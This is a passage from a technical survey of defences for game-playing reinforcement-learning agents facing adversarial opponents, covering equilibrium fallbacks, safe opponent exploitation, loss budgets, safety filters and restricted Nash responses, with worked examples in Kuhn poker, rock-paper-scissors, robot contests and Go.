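In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is the ideal fallback because its worst-case guarantee holds whether or not the alarm was correct. Small games can be solved exactly, but finding an equilibrium is harder in large ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* provides exact exploitability calculations for five large games, so a defender can check how far a candidate policy is from equilibrium in those games.

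In full-size poker, programs only approximate an equilibrium. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) built ReBeL, which combines self-play with search. It reached low exploitability in benchmark games and superhuman strength in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. For a defender, the low exploitability is more reassuring than the superhuman strength, because KataGo is also superhuman and adversarial policies have still beaten it.

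With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium policy loses its guarantee. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) points out that such a policy offers no meaningful protection against opponents who are not playing an equilibrium.

Nobody has an equilibrium policy for the robot games, so a defender might train a second policy to be robust. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022) trains an agent against a model of its opponent that fits the opponent's past play but stays close to equilibrium play. With no data on the opponent, the agent tries to be hard to exploit, and it adapts as data come in. In two-agent MuJoCo contests, the resulting policies adapted to a particular opponent and still had low exploitability. According to the paper, an agent trained against a model that isn't kept close to equilibrium play can overfit to one opponent and do badly against an adversary trained to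 exploit it.

A retrained copy of the victim could also serve as the fallback, with the original weights still used for normal play. The runner that Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned against a mix of blockers looks promising. The first adversary's win rate against it was about 77 percentage points lower than against the original runner, while the normal blocker's was only 9 points higher. With the same instant detector as before (90% detection and 2% false alarms), the fine-tuned runner would be worth using if more than about 0.3% of opponents were adversarial, compared with 0.8% for the mask.

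If an agent has several policies and doesn't know which is safest, it can learn to choose among them. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) studies agents that try to do nearly as well as the best policy in a finite set, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is relative to the policies in the set, so if an adversary beats all of them, the agent can meet the guarantee and still lose every game.

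### The price of playing it safe

An equilibrium policy limits losses but does little to exploit an opponent's mistakes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* calls it overly conservative against opponents of limited rationality.

Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, is small enough to calculate the cost exactly. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a jack, queen or king. The first player either checks or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second calls or folds. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins the pot. If the second player bets, the first calls or folds.

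When the agent plays second and its opponent checks, the equilibrium policy bets with every king, a third of its jacks, and no queens. The table compares the average chips per hand that the second player wins with this policy and with one that bets after every check.

| Agent's policy | Opponent checks, then always folds | Opponent checks, then calls with a queen or king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | +0.22 | +0.06 |
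| Always bets | +1.00 | −0.33 |

The equilibrium policy never averages less than 0.06 chips, which is the value of the game for the second player. Against the opponent who always folds, it wins less than a quarter of what the aggressive policy would.

A false alarm that moves the agent from constant betting to equilibrium play therefore reduces its winnings by 0.78 chips a hand against this weak opponent. The reduction would be almost zero against a strong opponent playing near equilibrium, because no policy can win much more than the value of the game against one. So an equilibrium fallback gives up the most when the normal opponents are weak and the main policy exploits them well.

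### GSCU: choosing by results

In *Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents*, Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022) tried to keep most of these gains with less risk. Their method, GSCU, has two stages of offline training and two components that run during play.

GSCU's first stage represents each opponent as a list of numbers called an embedding. It records play by many opponent policies and uses the recordings to train a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses the play into an embedding z, and the decoder uses z to predict what the opponent will do in a given situation. Opponents that behave alike should have similar embeddings.

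In the second stage, GSCU trains one policy, π(a | s, z), to respond well to whichever opponent z describes. Bayesian policy reuse would need a separate response for each known type. Because GSCU's policy takes z as an input, it can also respond to opponents between the types it trained on, though not necessarily well.

During play, GSCU keeps a probability distribution over z and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the opponent's actions, so the agent never has to classify the opponent as a single type. The greedy policy is the trained response combined with this estimate of z. If the estimate is wrong, the greedy policy may be exploitable, so GSCU also has a fixed conservative policy.

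The last component decides which of the two to use in each episode. It is an adversarial bandit algorithm, which learns from results to choose among options without assuming that those results follow any stable pattern. The standard example is EXP3, which University of Washington lecture notes set out. It gives each option i a weight w_i and picks it with probability p_i = w_i / Σ_j w_j. After a loss of size ℓ, it updates the weight of the chosen option only:

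w_i ← w_i · exp(−η · ℓ / p_i),

where η sets the speed of learning. Dividing by p_i makes up for the fact that the algorithm seldom sees results for options it seldom picks. If both policies start with equal weights, η is 0.1 and the greedy policy loses a game (ℓ = 1), the chance of picking it next time falls from 50% to 45%.

Regret is the difference between the agent's total loss and the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. For EXP3 with n options and T games, the expected regret is at most √(2nT log n) when losses lie between 0 and 1. With two options, this bound is about 17 after 100 games and 167 after 10,000. The average regret per game shrinks towards zero, but the bound gives almost no protection to an agent that meets an adversary for only a few games.

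Fu and colleagues state that choosing between the two policies gives GSCU lower regret in theory than always using either one. They tested it in Kuhn poker and a predator-prey game, where it outperformed the leading methods of the time. Their published code has four test settings for each game: opponents from the training set, new opponents, a mixture of the two, and opponents that adapt during the test. For the adaptive setting in Kuhn poker, the code includes five starting policies.

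The adaptive setting is the closest of the four to an attack on the combined policy, because the opponent responds to everything the agent does, including its switches. But an opponent that adapts during a test probably gets much less practice than Gleave and colleagues' adversaries had. Good results in this setting are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that GSCU would withstand a dedicated attacker.

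A regret bound also means less against an adaptive opponent. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that ordinary regret treats the sequence of losses as fixed. It compares the agent's losses with those the conservative policy would have had against the moves the opponent actually made, but the opponent might have moved differently if the agent had. For example, an opponent could play badly and let the greedy policy win, then exploit that policy once the agent relies on it.

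GSCU has no separate detector. Its agent switches to the conservative policy because the greedy one has been losing, so a strange but harmless opponent, like the robot that moves at random, would not trigger a switch. However, the agent has to lose some games first, whereas the Galway detector could intervene partway through a single game.

### MLAH: a policy for attacks and a policy for normal play

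*Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) describes an earlier system, Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH). It trains a nominal policy for normal conditions, an adversarial sub-policy for use under attack, and a master policy that picks between them at each timestep.

The master policy sees only two numbers, one advantage estimate for each sub-policy. In its simplest form, the advantage at step t is

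A_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward, V is the total future reward that the agent expects from a state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. It measures how much better or worse things went than expected. If the agent expected 10 points, received 1 and now expects 6 more, the advantage is about −3. A run of negative values under the nominal policy suggests that something is wrong.

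Unlike an adversarial opponent, the attacker in this threat model corrupts the agent's observations, cannot touch the rewards, and comes and goes while the agent is still learning. Havens and colleagues argue that such an attack is hard to hide from MLAH. An attacker might feed the agent a believable series of false states, but the rewards would still fall short of what the agent expected from those states.

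This argument is weaker in games that give a reward only at the end. Until then r_t is zero, so the advantage depends entirely on the agent's own forecasts. An advantage estimate based on KataGo's overconfident forecasts would have stayed close to zero for most of the game.

Havens and colleagues acknowledge that, even in their own setting, the agent can detect the attacker only after receiving a lower reward than expected, and that it may need to go through long attacks before the master policy learns to interpret the advantage estimates.

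Havens and colleagues tested MLAH mainly on an inverted pendulum, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The attacker added random errors to the observations without tailoring them to the agent's policy. They first replaced the master with an oracle that always correctly signalled whether an attack was under way. In one test, attacked and normal periods each lasted about 200 steps on average. An ordinary agent that learned a single policy earned 47% of its normal return once the attacks stopped, while the agent with two policies earned 99%. During training, with the attacks included, the figures were 24% and 55%.

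A learned master policy then started with two untrained sub-policies and, after some initial learning, used one during attacks and the other between them, with few exceptions. The return figures come from the oracle version, though, so they don't reflect any drop in return from late or mistaken switches.

The clearest benefit in these results is to normal play. Keeping experience gathered under attack out of the nominal policy's training prevented the kind of forgetting that Gleave and colleagues saw when they retrained the runner against the adversary alone. However, the adversarial sub-policy learns only from past attacks, so it may not cope with a new one.

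### Recognising the opponent is not enough

MLAH and the Galway system both assume that knowing what the agent is facing is enough to determine the right policy. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 opponent follows a simple rule, a level-1 agent is trained to beat it, a level-2 opponent is trained to beat that agent, and so on.

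Each new policy on either side is a best response to the other side's policy one level down. Kalanther and colleagues built a ladder like this for a pursuit game on a 25 × 25 grid, where an evader tries to reach its destination within 100 steps. One pursuer watches from above the buildings, and another searches at ground level and can catch the evader. The ladder had nine evader policies and nine pursuer policies, with each pursuer policy trained against one evader. At test time the evader's level stayed fixed, but the pursuers didn't know which level it was and had to choose one of their nine policies at every step.

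Kalanther and colleagues compared two ways to choose the pursuers' policy. The obvious one is to train a classifier to recognise the evader's level and then use the matching policy. The other is to train a selector by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for catching the evader. The selector's return was 19.8% higher than that of a classifier trained on games in which the pursuers never switched policy, and 11.2% higher than that of a classifier trained on games that included its own switches.

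One explanation is that recognising an opponent and responding well to it are different goals. Classification accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but the best reply to the most likely opponent may be terrible against the others. The runner in You Shall Not Pass has the same problem, because it should put the mask on once the probability that the blocker is adversarial passes 27%, even though the blocker is still probably normal at that point.

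The other explanation is distribution shift, in which the agent encounters situations unlike those in its training. Each pursuer policy trained on games it played from the start, so when it takes over halfway through, it may handle the positions that other policies created badly. Classifiers have the same problem. The one trained without switches began to lose accuracy after about five steps, even though it was receiving more information, while the other generally became more accurate as the game went on.

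When used from the start of the game, each of the nine policies did 32% better on average than the alternatives against the evader it was trained to catch. Yet the successful selector often chose a policy trained against a different evader, and late in the game it chose the matching policy about as often as random choice would, or less.

Kalanther and colleagues tested the effect of switching by letting a classifier choose the policy for the first d steps, then revealing the evader's true level and using the matching policy for the rest. Returns fell rapidly as d increased, and for large enough d they dropped below the selector's.

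This is weaker evidence for distribution shift than it looks. When the delay is as long as the game, the classifier plays the whole game alone, and it was already known to do worse than the selector. Returns would also fall if the matching policy played perfectly but had too little time left to make a catch. A more direct test would start all nine policies from the same mid-game positions and check whether the matching one still did best. Either way, the result shows that perfect recognition is of limited use when it comes late.

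The selector also trained against the same nine evaders it faced in the test. An evader from outside the ladder, or one trained to exploit the selector, might be much harder to catch.

Even an exact equilibrium policy can lose its guarantee if it takes over in the middle of a hand of poker. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player always checks. If the opponent then bets, the first player always calls with a king, calls with a queen a third of the time, and always folds a jack. Suppose the agent goes first and its main policy bets with every king and checks with any other card, but the agent switches to the equilibrium policy after that first action. When the agent checks, the opponent can infer that it doesn't have a king and can safely bluff with every jack. Against the best opponent, the agent loses an average of 0.22 chips a hand, compared with 0.06 if it plays the equilibrium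 from the start. In games with hidden information, it is safer to switch between hands.

For robots, the defender could reduce the problem by training the fallback from the positions in which alarms occur, such as when a runner is already off balance. A policy trained only from the starting line might seldom be trained on those positions.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action separately, so the agent doesn't have to change its whole policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) presents filters for a touchdown game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to cross the other's line and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

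A safety filter checks every action the robot's main policy proposes, so it doesn't need to determine whether the opponent is abnormal. At each step, a learned critic estimates whether the robot could stay safe after the proposed action, even against the opponent's most harmful actions. If so, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest safe action it can find, or uses a separately trained safety policy if it finds none.

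Wu and colleagues prove that filtering need not make a policy exploitable, under several conditions:

- The game is zero-sum, and the rules always identify a single player at fault when both break a safety rule.
- Play starts in a state from which each player can stay safe whatever the other does.
- Both players have perfect filters, which block every unsafe action and leave every safe one unchanged.
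- The main policies are in equilibrium in the game with the filters included.

The filtered policies are then also in equilibrium in the original game, provided that both players are restricted to safe policies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, they could have made the same gain in the filtered game, because the filter leaves safe policies unchanged. That would contradict the assumption that the policies were in equilibrium in the filtered game.

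The filter still keeps the robot safe from a reckless opponent, but because the theorem covers only safe policies, it doesn't rule out that such an opponent could win more often than a safe one. This limit matters a great deal for adversarial opponents. For example, the theorem wouldn't cover an opponent that threw itself on the ground, as in You Shall Not Pass, although that opponent would lose immediately in the robot's game.

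In simulation, robots that trained and played with the filter won 76.5% of games against a pool of nine methods. Against these robots, the strongest opponent in the pool had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. Wu and colleagues call this margin empirical exploitability. They did not train an adversary against the finished policies, so the true exploitability could be much higher. Even with the filter, the robots broke a safety rule in 10% of games.

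A defence that does not change the victim's training would have to add the filter afterwards. Wu and colleagues tried this on robots trained with four other methods, both in the symmetric game and in a version where one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Training method | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
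|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Adding the filter reduced safety violations in the symmetric game but made little difference to win rates. In the attack-and-defence game, it cut the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with a filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, and the filter's constant corrections disrupted their play. Robots trained with the filter won 77.5% of their attack-and-defence games.

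Adding a fallback to a finished agent can disrupt it. A filter that is nearly harmless to a policy trained with it can badly disrupt a policy trained without it. A mask could have the same effect, because the victim never trained with one.

### A fallback with different weaknesses

Suppose the alarm sounds in state s. Against an opponent with policy ρ, the gain from switching is

v_s(π_f, ρ) − v_s(π_v, ρ),

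where v_s is the expected reward from that state onwards. If the opponent beats the fallback as easily as it beats the victim, the gain is zero however fast and accurate the detector is. The fallback must therefore not share the main policy's weakness.

The fine-tuned runner fails this test, although switching to it after a false alarm does little harm. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against it that won 88% of their games, compared with 76% against the original runner. An agent that recognised this adversary at the start of the game and switched to the fine-tuned runner would therefore lose more often than one that kept using the original.

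An exact equilibrium policy played from the start of a game has no weakness, so it can't share one with the victim. With any other fallback, the defender has to test for shared weaknesses. Playing the known adversary against the fallback is a start, but that test would have made the fine-tuned runner look safe. Training a new adversary against the fallback and then playing it against the victim would be more informative. A stricter test would train one adversary against both policies and reward it according to the worse of its two results. If that adversary still wins most of its games, the defender needs to replace the fallback before improving the detector.

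## Can a switching rule be safe against every opponent?

Suppose the agent plays the same opponent for T rounds of a game with value v*, and switches only between rounds. Its combined policy consists of the victim, the alarm and the fallback. If no opponent can keep the agent's expected total payoff below T·v*, even by playing the best response to all three together, the combined policy is an equilibrium policy for the repeated game and is safe against every opponent. Most switching rules don't meet this standard, but for some the shortfall is bounded.

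### A bound on the total loss

Call the amount by which the agent's payoff falls below v* its loss. The agent plays the victim's policy for N rounds and the fallback for the other T − N. In each round with the fallback, it loses at most e_f on average, where e_f is the fallback's exploitability. Therefore

expected total loss ≤ E[loss in the first N rounds] + E[T − N] · e_f.

The second term is zero if the fallback is an equilibrium strategy, but it can reach 50 points in a 1,000-round match if the fallback's exploitability is 0.05 points per round.

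An alarm based on behaviour puts no limit on the first term. The rock-lover from the first section loses 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper. If its detector adds up plain surprise, the alarm never sounds, so it loses 250 points in 1,000 rounds. A likelihood-ratio detector does better, but an opponent with a small bias can still win an unlimited number of points as the match gets longer.

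The agent can cap the first term by keeping an account of its losses. It starts with a budget B and updates the balance k after every round:

k_1 = B, and k_{t+1} = k_t + u(π_t, b_t) − v*.

Here b_t is the opponent's action and u(π_t, b_t) is the average payoff of the agent's policy against that action. The agent uses the victim's policy only while the balance k is at least e_v, the most that this policy can lose on average in one round, and otherwise plays an equilibrium policy. The balance therefore never falls below zero, so the expected total loss is at most B, no matter how long the match lasts or what the opponent knows.

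The table compares a budget of 5 points with the likelihood-ratio alarm from the section on behaviour, which used a threshold of 100 and a correct model of the opponent's bias.

| How often the opponent plays paper | Points lost before the likelihood-ratio alarm | Points lost under the budget | Average rounds until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.25 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% | about 5 | 5 | 80 |
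| 40% | about 12 | 5 | 200 |
| 35% | about 46 | 5 | 800 |

The likelihood-ratio alarm is better at limiting the damage from blatant attacks, and the budget is better for subtle ones. An agent could use both and switch as soon as either one triggers.

The budget also produces false alarms, but most do little harm. Against a normal opponent who picks each move a third of the time, the rock-lover has about a 44% chance of using up its budget within 1,000 rounds. Switching doesn't change its average score, which is zero with either policy. Against a weak opponent who plays scissors 40% of the time, the rock-lover wins on average, and the chance that it ever uses up its budget is 0.3%.

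The account uses average payoffs. If the agent recorded its actual wins and losses instead, the cap would still hold, apart from a small overshoot, but luck would move the balance much more, and the chance of a switch against the weak scissors-player would rise from 0.3% to 69%. GSCU's bandit also switches based on results, though its regret bound grows with the length of the match.

### Gifts

With a budget of zero, the agent has to start with the equilibrium policy and can take risks only after it has built up some budget. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) determines when this is possible. It disproves Ganzfried and Sandholm's earlier conjecture that no algorithm could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game.

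An obvious way to exploit an opponent is to play the equilibrium policy until a weakness appears, then switch to the best reply. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) points out that a deceptive opponent can turn this approach against the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent could play rock for 100 rounds, wait for the agent to answer with paper, then switch to scissors. The opponent gives up nothing on average during those 100 rounds, because every move does equally well against an agent that picks at random. A safe agent therefore has to keep picking at random, however long the opponent plays rock.

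If rock-paper-scissors gains a fourth move, forfeit, which loses to the other three and ties with itself, the equilibrium policy stays the same because forfeit is never worth playing. But an opponent who forfeits against that policy gives the agent a point. The forfeit is a gift, meaning an action that does worse against the agent's equilibrium policy than the opponent's best reply. The agent's balance rises from 0 to 1, so it can safely play one round of pure paper, which loses at most 1 point. If the opponent plays rock, the balance rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, the balance falls to 0 and the agent returns to equilibrium with no overall loss.

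This generalises using SAFE(ε), the set of policies with exploitability of at most ε, where SAFE(0) contains the equilibrium policies. In each round, the agent picks the policy in SAFE(k_t) that does best against its model of the opponent, then updates k as before. This is Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, known as "risk what you've won in expectation". In a more cautious version, the agent plays an equilibrium policy until k is at least the exploitability of the best reply to the model. In another, the agent lets its gifts accumulate and exploits the opponent only near the end of the match.

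The words "in expectation" are essential. Suppose the agent counts its actual winnings in plain rock-paper-scissors, and risks a point whenever it is a point ahead. It plays randomly in the first round and wins a third of the time. After a win it plays paper, and an opponent who knows the rule replies with scissors. The agent then loses the point it won, but after a first-round loss it doesn't, on average, win the point back, so it averages −1/3 of a point over the two rounds.

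In poker, the accounting is harder because the agent sees only part of the opponent's policy. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) gives the rule for games in which players reveal their cards after each hand. The agent assumes that the opponent made the observed moves with the revealed card and played as well as possible in every other situation. The agent then credits itself with its average payoff against that assumed opponent.

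The opponent from the previous section checks in Kuhn poker and then folds to every bet. Folding a queen does as well as calling against the equilibrium policy, so it is not a gift. Folding a king is a mistake, and the agent's balance rises by 1/6 of a chip each time it sees one. It sees one only when the opponent has a king and the agent is bluffing with a jack, which happens once in 18 hands. The policy of always betting has an exploitability of 0.39 chips, so the agent needs three such folds, or 54 hands on average, before its balance is large enough to use that policy for one hand. Over those 54 hands, the opponent's folds have actually given away about 9 chips.

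If folded cards stay hidden, as in ordinary poker, the agent must allow for the chance that each fold was a queen. Its balance then never rises, even against an opponent who folds every hand. The guarantee still holds, but an agent that starts with a balance of zero may never get to use its main policy.

Allowing a small loss would avoid this problem. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposed an account that grows a little every round even without gifts, for example by β/t in round t. With β = 1, the additions total 7.5 points after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but safety is guaranteed only in the limit of an endless match.

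### Restricted Nash response

The simplest way for an agent to take some risk is to toss a weighted coin each round, playing the best reply to its model of the opponent on heads and the equilibrium policy on tails. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced a better method, the restricted Nash response, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*.

The agent solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability p and can otherwise play freely. The agent doesn't know which applies in any given game. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium policy of the original game, and at p = 1 it is the best reply to the model. For values in between, the policy exploits the model as much as it can while still guarding against an opponent who plays freely.

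For rock-paper-scissors with a model that always plays rock, the solutions are simple enough to find by hand.

| Value of p | Agent's policy | Average payoff if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

A coin toss with an exploitability of 0.33 would earn only 0.33 against the model, half as much as the restricted response in the middle row. The coin toss earns less because it sometimes plays scissors, which loses to rock. The restricted response plays rock instead, which protects the agent against an opponent who plays scissors to beat its paper.

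This advantage isn't available in every game. Matching pennies has only two moves, so each bit of extra payoff against the model adds the same amount of exploitability. Li, Handina and colleagues found this trade-off for untrusted beliefs about an opponent's type. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* also gives upper and lower bounds on the best possible trade-off in wider classes of game, including stochastic games, whose states change, as in the robot contests.

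### Checking each policy before playing it

A restricted response limits the damage from a wrong model, but p doesn't directly measure how exploitable that response is. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, therefore calculate the exploitability of each new policy before the agent plays it.

The agent starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a frequency as abnormal only when a confidence interval, valid at every point in the match, lies clearly outside the equilibrium range. It then builds a cautious model of the opponent from the abnormal frequencies and computes a restricted response, which assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. Next, it searches the whole game tree for the strategy that would beat this response by the most. If the response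 would lose more than a set budget per hand to that strategy, the agent discards it and tries a lower p. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but cannot push its exploitability over the budget.

Li and Huang tested several rules in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with 288 distinct decision situations. The agent played 800 hands against each of 24 opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the rest made small errors throughout the game. The table gives the gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the hands.

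| Rule | Average gain in chips per hand | Highest exploitability of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between best reply and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response checked against the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Switch to best reply after trial bets show a profit | 0.034 | Not certified |

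The coin toss earned about as much as the restricted responses but was more than ten times as exploitable. Most of the improvement seems to come from the restricted response, since a fixed p did almost as well as the checked version. Only the checked version has the guarantee, though. With p fixed at 0.7, the agent played policies whose exploitability was well over the budget.

The last rule in the table shows a risk of switching based on payoffs. Its agent played the equilibrium policy but tried to exploit a suspected weakness in a tenth of the hands, and switched fully only once these trials had made money. It lost overall to three opponents because the trials lost chips and the evidence never became strong enough for a switch. An agent that runs such trials must also count their losses against its budget.

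Li and Huang also ran attacks on the agent. In one, the opponent made obvious mistakes until the agent started exploiting them, then played the best reply to the agent's current policy. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. No hand in the attacks had an expected loss above the calculated limit, but this mainly confirms that the code works, since the limit is by definition the worst case.

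This guarantee is much looser than Ganzfried and Sandholm's. A budget of 0.15 chips a hand permits a total loss of 120 chips in 800 hands, whereas the rule based on gifts permits none. The looser guarantee lets the agent take risks without waiting for gifts, but the agent must still detect a weakness before exploiting it. Of the 12 opponents with small errors, it began to exploit 1 within 800 hands and 7 within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it won nothing extra from three opponents with glaring mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, because the situations that led to those mistakes came up too rarely.

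*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an older method that bases its safety guarantee on the opponent model instead. The method keeps a set of possible opponent policies that contains the true one with high probability, so the agent's expected payoff stays above the minimax value with high probability. This protection is weaker against an opponent that deliberately changes its play, because past observations may be of little use in predicting its next policy.

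### When the starting policy is itself exploitable

These methods start from an equilibrium policy or a very close approximation, which is rarely available in large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v* in the calculation with v′, the worst-case payoff of the agent's existing policy. They call an algorithm prime-safe if its expected total payoff over T rounds is at least T·v′.

They tested the idea in two enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, one with six cards and one with four bet sizes. To get imperfect starting policies, they solved smaller versions of each game and extended the solutions to the full game. The agent always went first, and each match lasted 1,000 hands. One opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best reply.

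In the six-card game, a policy extended from the three-card game had a worst case of −0.098 chips a hand. Without any exploitation, it averaged −0.085 against the opponent that switched and +0.036 against one that played at random throughout. When the agent also risked its expected winnings to exploit the opponent, the averages rose to −0.047 and +0.481. The version that waits until the end to risk those winnings did slightly worse against the switching opponent than the policy without exploitation.

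Surprisingly, the agent that started from this weak policy won more from the random opponent than the +0.270 averaged by an agent that started from a near-equilibrium policy. This is probably because its baseline, v′, was lower. When v′ is low, even ordinary play by the opponent adds to the balance, so the agent can take bigger risks sooner.

That makes prime-safety a weak guarantee for a badly exploitable victim. The You Shall Not Pass runner wins only 14% of its games against the known adversary, so a prime-safe version of the runner would guarantee a win rate of at most 14%. The Go program KataGo lost 97.3% of its games to an adversary, so its guaranteed win rate would be less than 3%. Prime-safety would ensure that exploiting opponents doesn't lower the agent's worst-case result, but it would not fix the weakness that the adversary uses.

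In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) also relax the definition of safety. They argue that the traditional definition is too strict because even agents that never try to exploit anyone are somewhat exploitable in large games. Their alternative, adaptation safety, requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the agent more exploitable. Jeary and Turrini's agent may play a riskier policy for a few hands once it has enough gifts to offset the risk, whereas adaptation safety limits how exploitable the policy itself can be. Ge and colleagues built a search method that meets this condition and tested it in poker games.

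Searching during play also saves computation. A restricted Nash response requires a new solution of the whole game each time the model changes, which took Li and Huang's program 7 seconds in Leduc and 35 in the larger version. Safe Exploitation Search, the method in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, re-solves only the part of the game that the players have reached. Its guarantee limits the exploitability of the new policy to that of a reference policy plus

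2Δ / (1 − (2r + 1)α).

Here Δ measures errors in the values the search assigns to the opponent's possible starting points, and α sets how much the search relies on the opponent model. The quantity r is the largest relative difference between how often the modelled opponent reaches a starting point and how often an equilibrium player would.

The guarantee holds only while the denominator is positive. If r is 0.5, α must be below 0.5. If the modelled opponent reaches some position 11 times as often as an equilibrium player would, r is 10 and α must be below 1/21. The guarantee is therefore weakest against opponents that play very strangely, as most known adversaries do.

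### Games in which both players can gain

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent that exploits the agent may have something to lose. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) uses this in an algorithm called LAFF, which searches among sub-algorithms that are each suited to one class of opponent. LAFF switches to a policy that punishes the opponent when it finds evidence of being exploited.

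DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's average regret shrinks to zero against every class of opponent except exploitative ones. Against exploitative opponents, they prove only that the opponent's own total regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. The switch therefore deters exploitation as well as defending against it, because an opponent that cares about its payoff should cooperate.

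In a zero-sum game, the players have no joint gain to withhold, and an equilibrium fallback can only cap the adversary's expected payoff at the value of the game. An adversary with a fixed policy wouldn't respond to incentives anyway.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea behind restricted Nash responses to games with several players or without strictly opposed interests. The agent assumes that each opponent follows a model with some probability and otherwise plays a self-interested best response. This assumption is milder than the worst case, so the agent is less protected against an opponent whose only aim is to make it lose.

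### What is missing in the robot games and Go

In the robot games, the agent could use the account of losses only if it knew its average payoff against each of the opponent's actions. But a robot's payoff arrives only when the game ends and depends on hundreds of actions by both players. The victim's forecasts could replace the missing payoffs, but KataGo's were so overconfident that the account would have missed almost all of the loss until the end of the game.

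The agent could instead treat each game as one round and record wins and losses. Suppose the You Shall Not Pass runner has a baseline of one win in three games and a budget of 5 wins below that. Against the adversary, it would use up the budget in about 26 games on average. Against the normal blocker, which it beats in 53% of games, the chance of ever using it up is below 0.1%. This alarm is workable over a long series against one opponent, but it doesn't protect the agent within a single game or against an attacker who returns under a new name.

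The runner would then need a safe fallback policy. The masked runner wins only 22% of games against the normal blocker, so it would lose at least another 11 wins per 100 games relative to the same baseline. No one has an equilibrium policy for these games, and the fallback's true exploitability is unknown. The training method in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* produced policies that were hard to exploit in MuJoCo tests. But testing against trained attackers gives only a lower bound on e_f, and the second term of the bound on total loss requires an upper bound.

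The baseline v* can also be hard to determine. It is an even score in symmetric contests such as sumo, or Go with randomly assigned colours, but nobody knows how often the best possible runner would win in You Shall Not Pass. The one-in-three baseline is a guess based on play against one normal blocker, so even a runner that stayed within its budget might be far below the true value of the game. Prime-safety instead needs the victim's own worst-case score v′, which is no easier to find, because each trained adversary shows only that v′ is no higher than the victim's score against that adversary.

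## What happened when Go programs were guarded against a known exploit?

A Go program has no exact equilibrium policy to fall back on and can't play with the opponent's stones hidden, but its developer can block a known exploit by adding a rule, without changing the network. Wang and colleagues added such a rule to KataGo and then repeated their attack, which makes Go the best-documented case of a guard facing a renewed attack.

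In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only their stones surround.

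At the end of a game, human players usually agree on which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before scoring. Under the computer rules in these experiments, almost every stone left on the board counts, so a player who controls a large area but has left a few enemy stones in it may score nothing for the empty points there.

### The passing exploit

KataGo's network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo normally searches through possible continuations before it moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, each of which adds about one position. Without search, KataGo picks moves straight from the network's probabilities and plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

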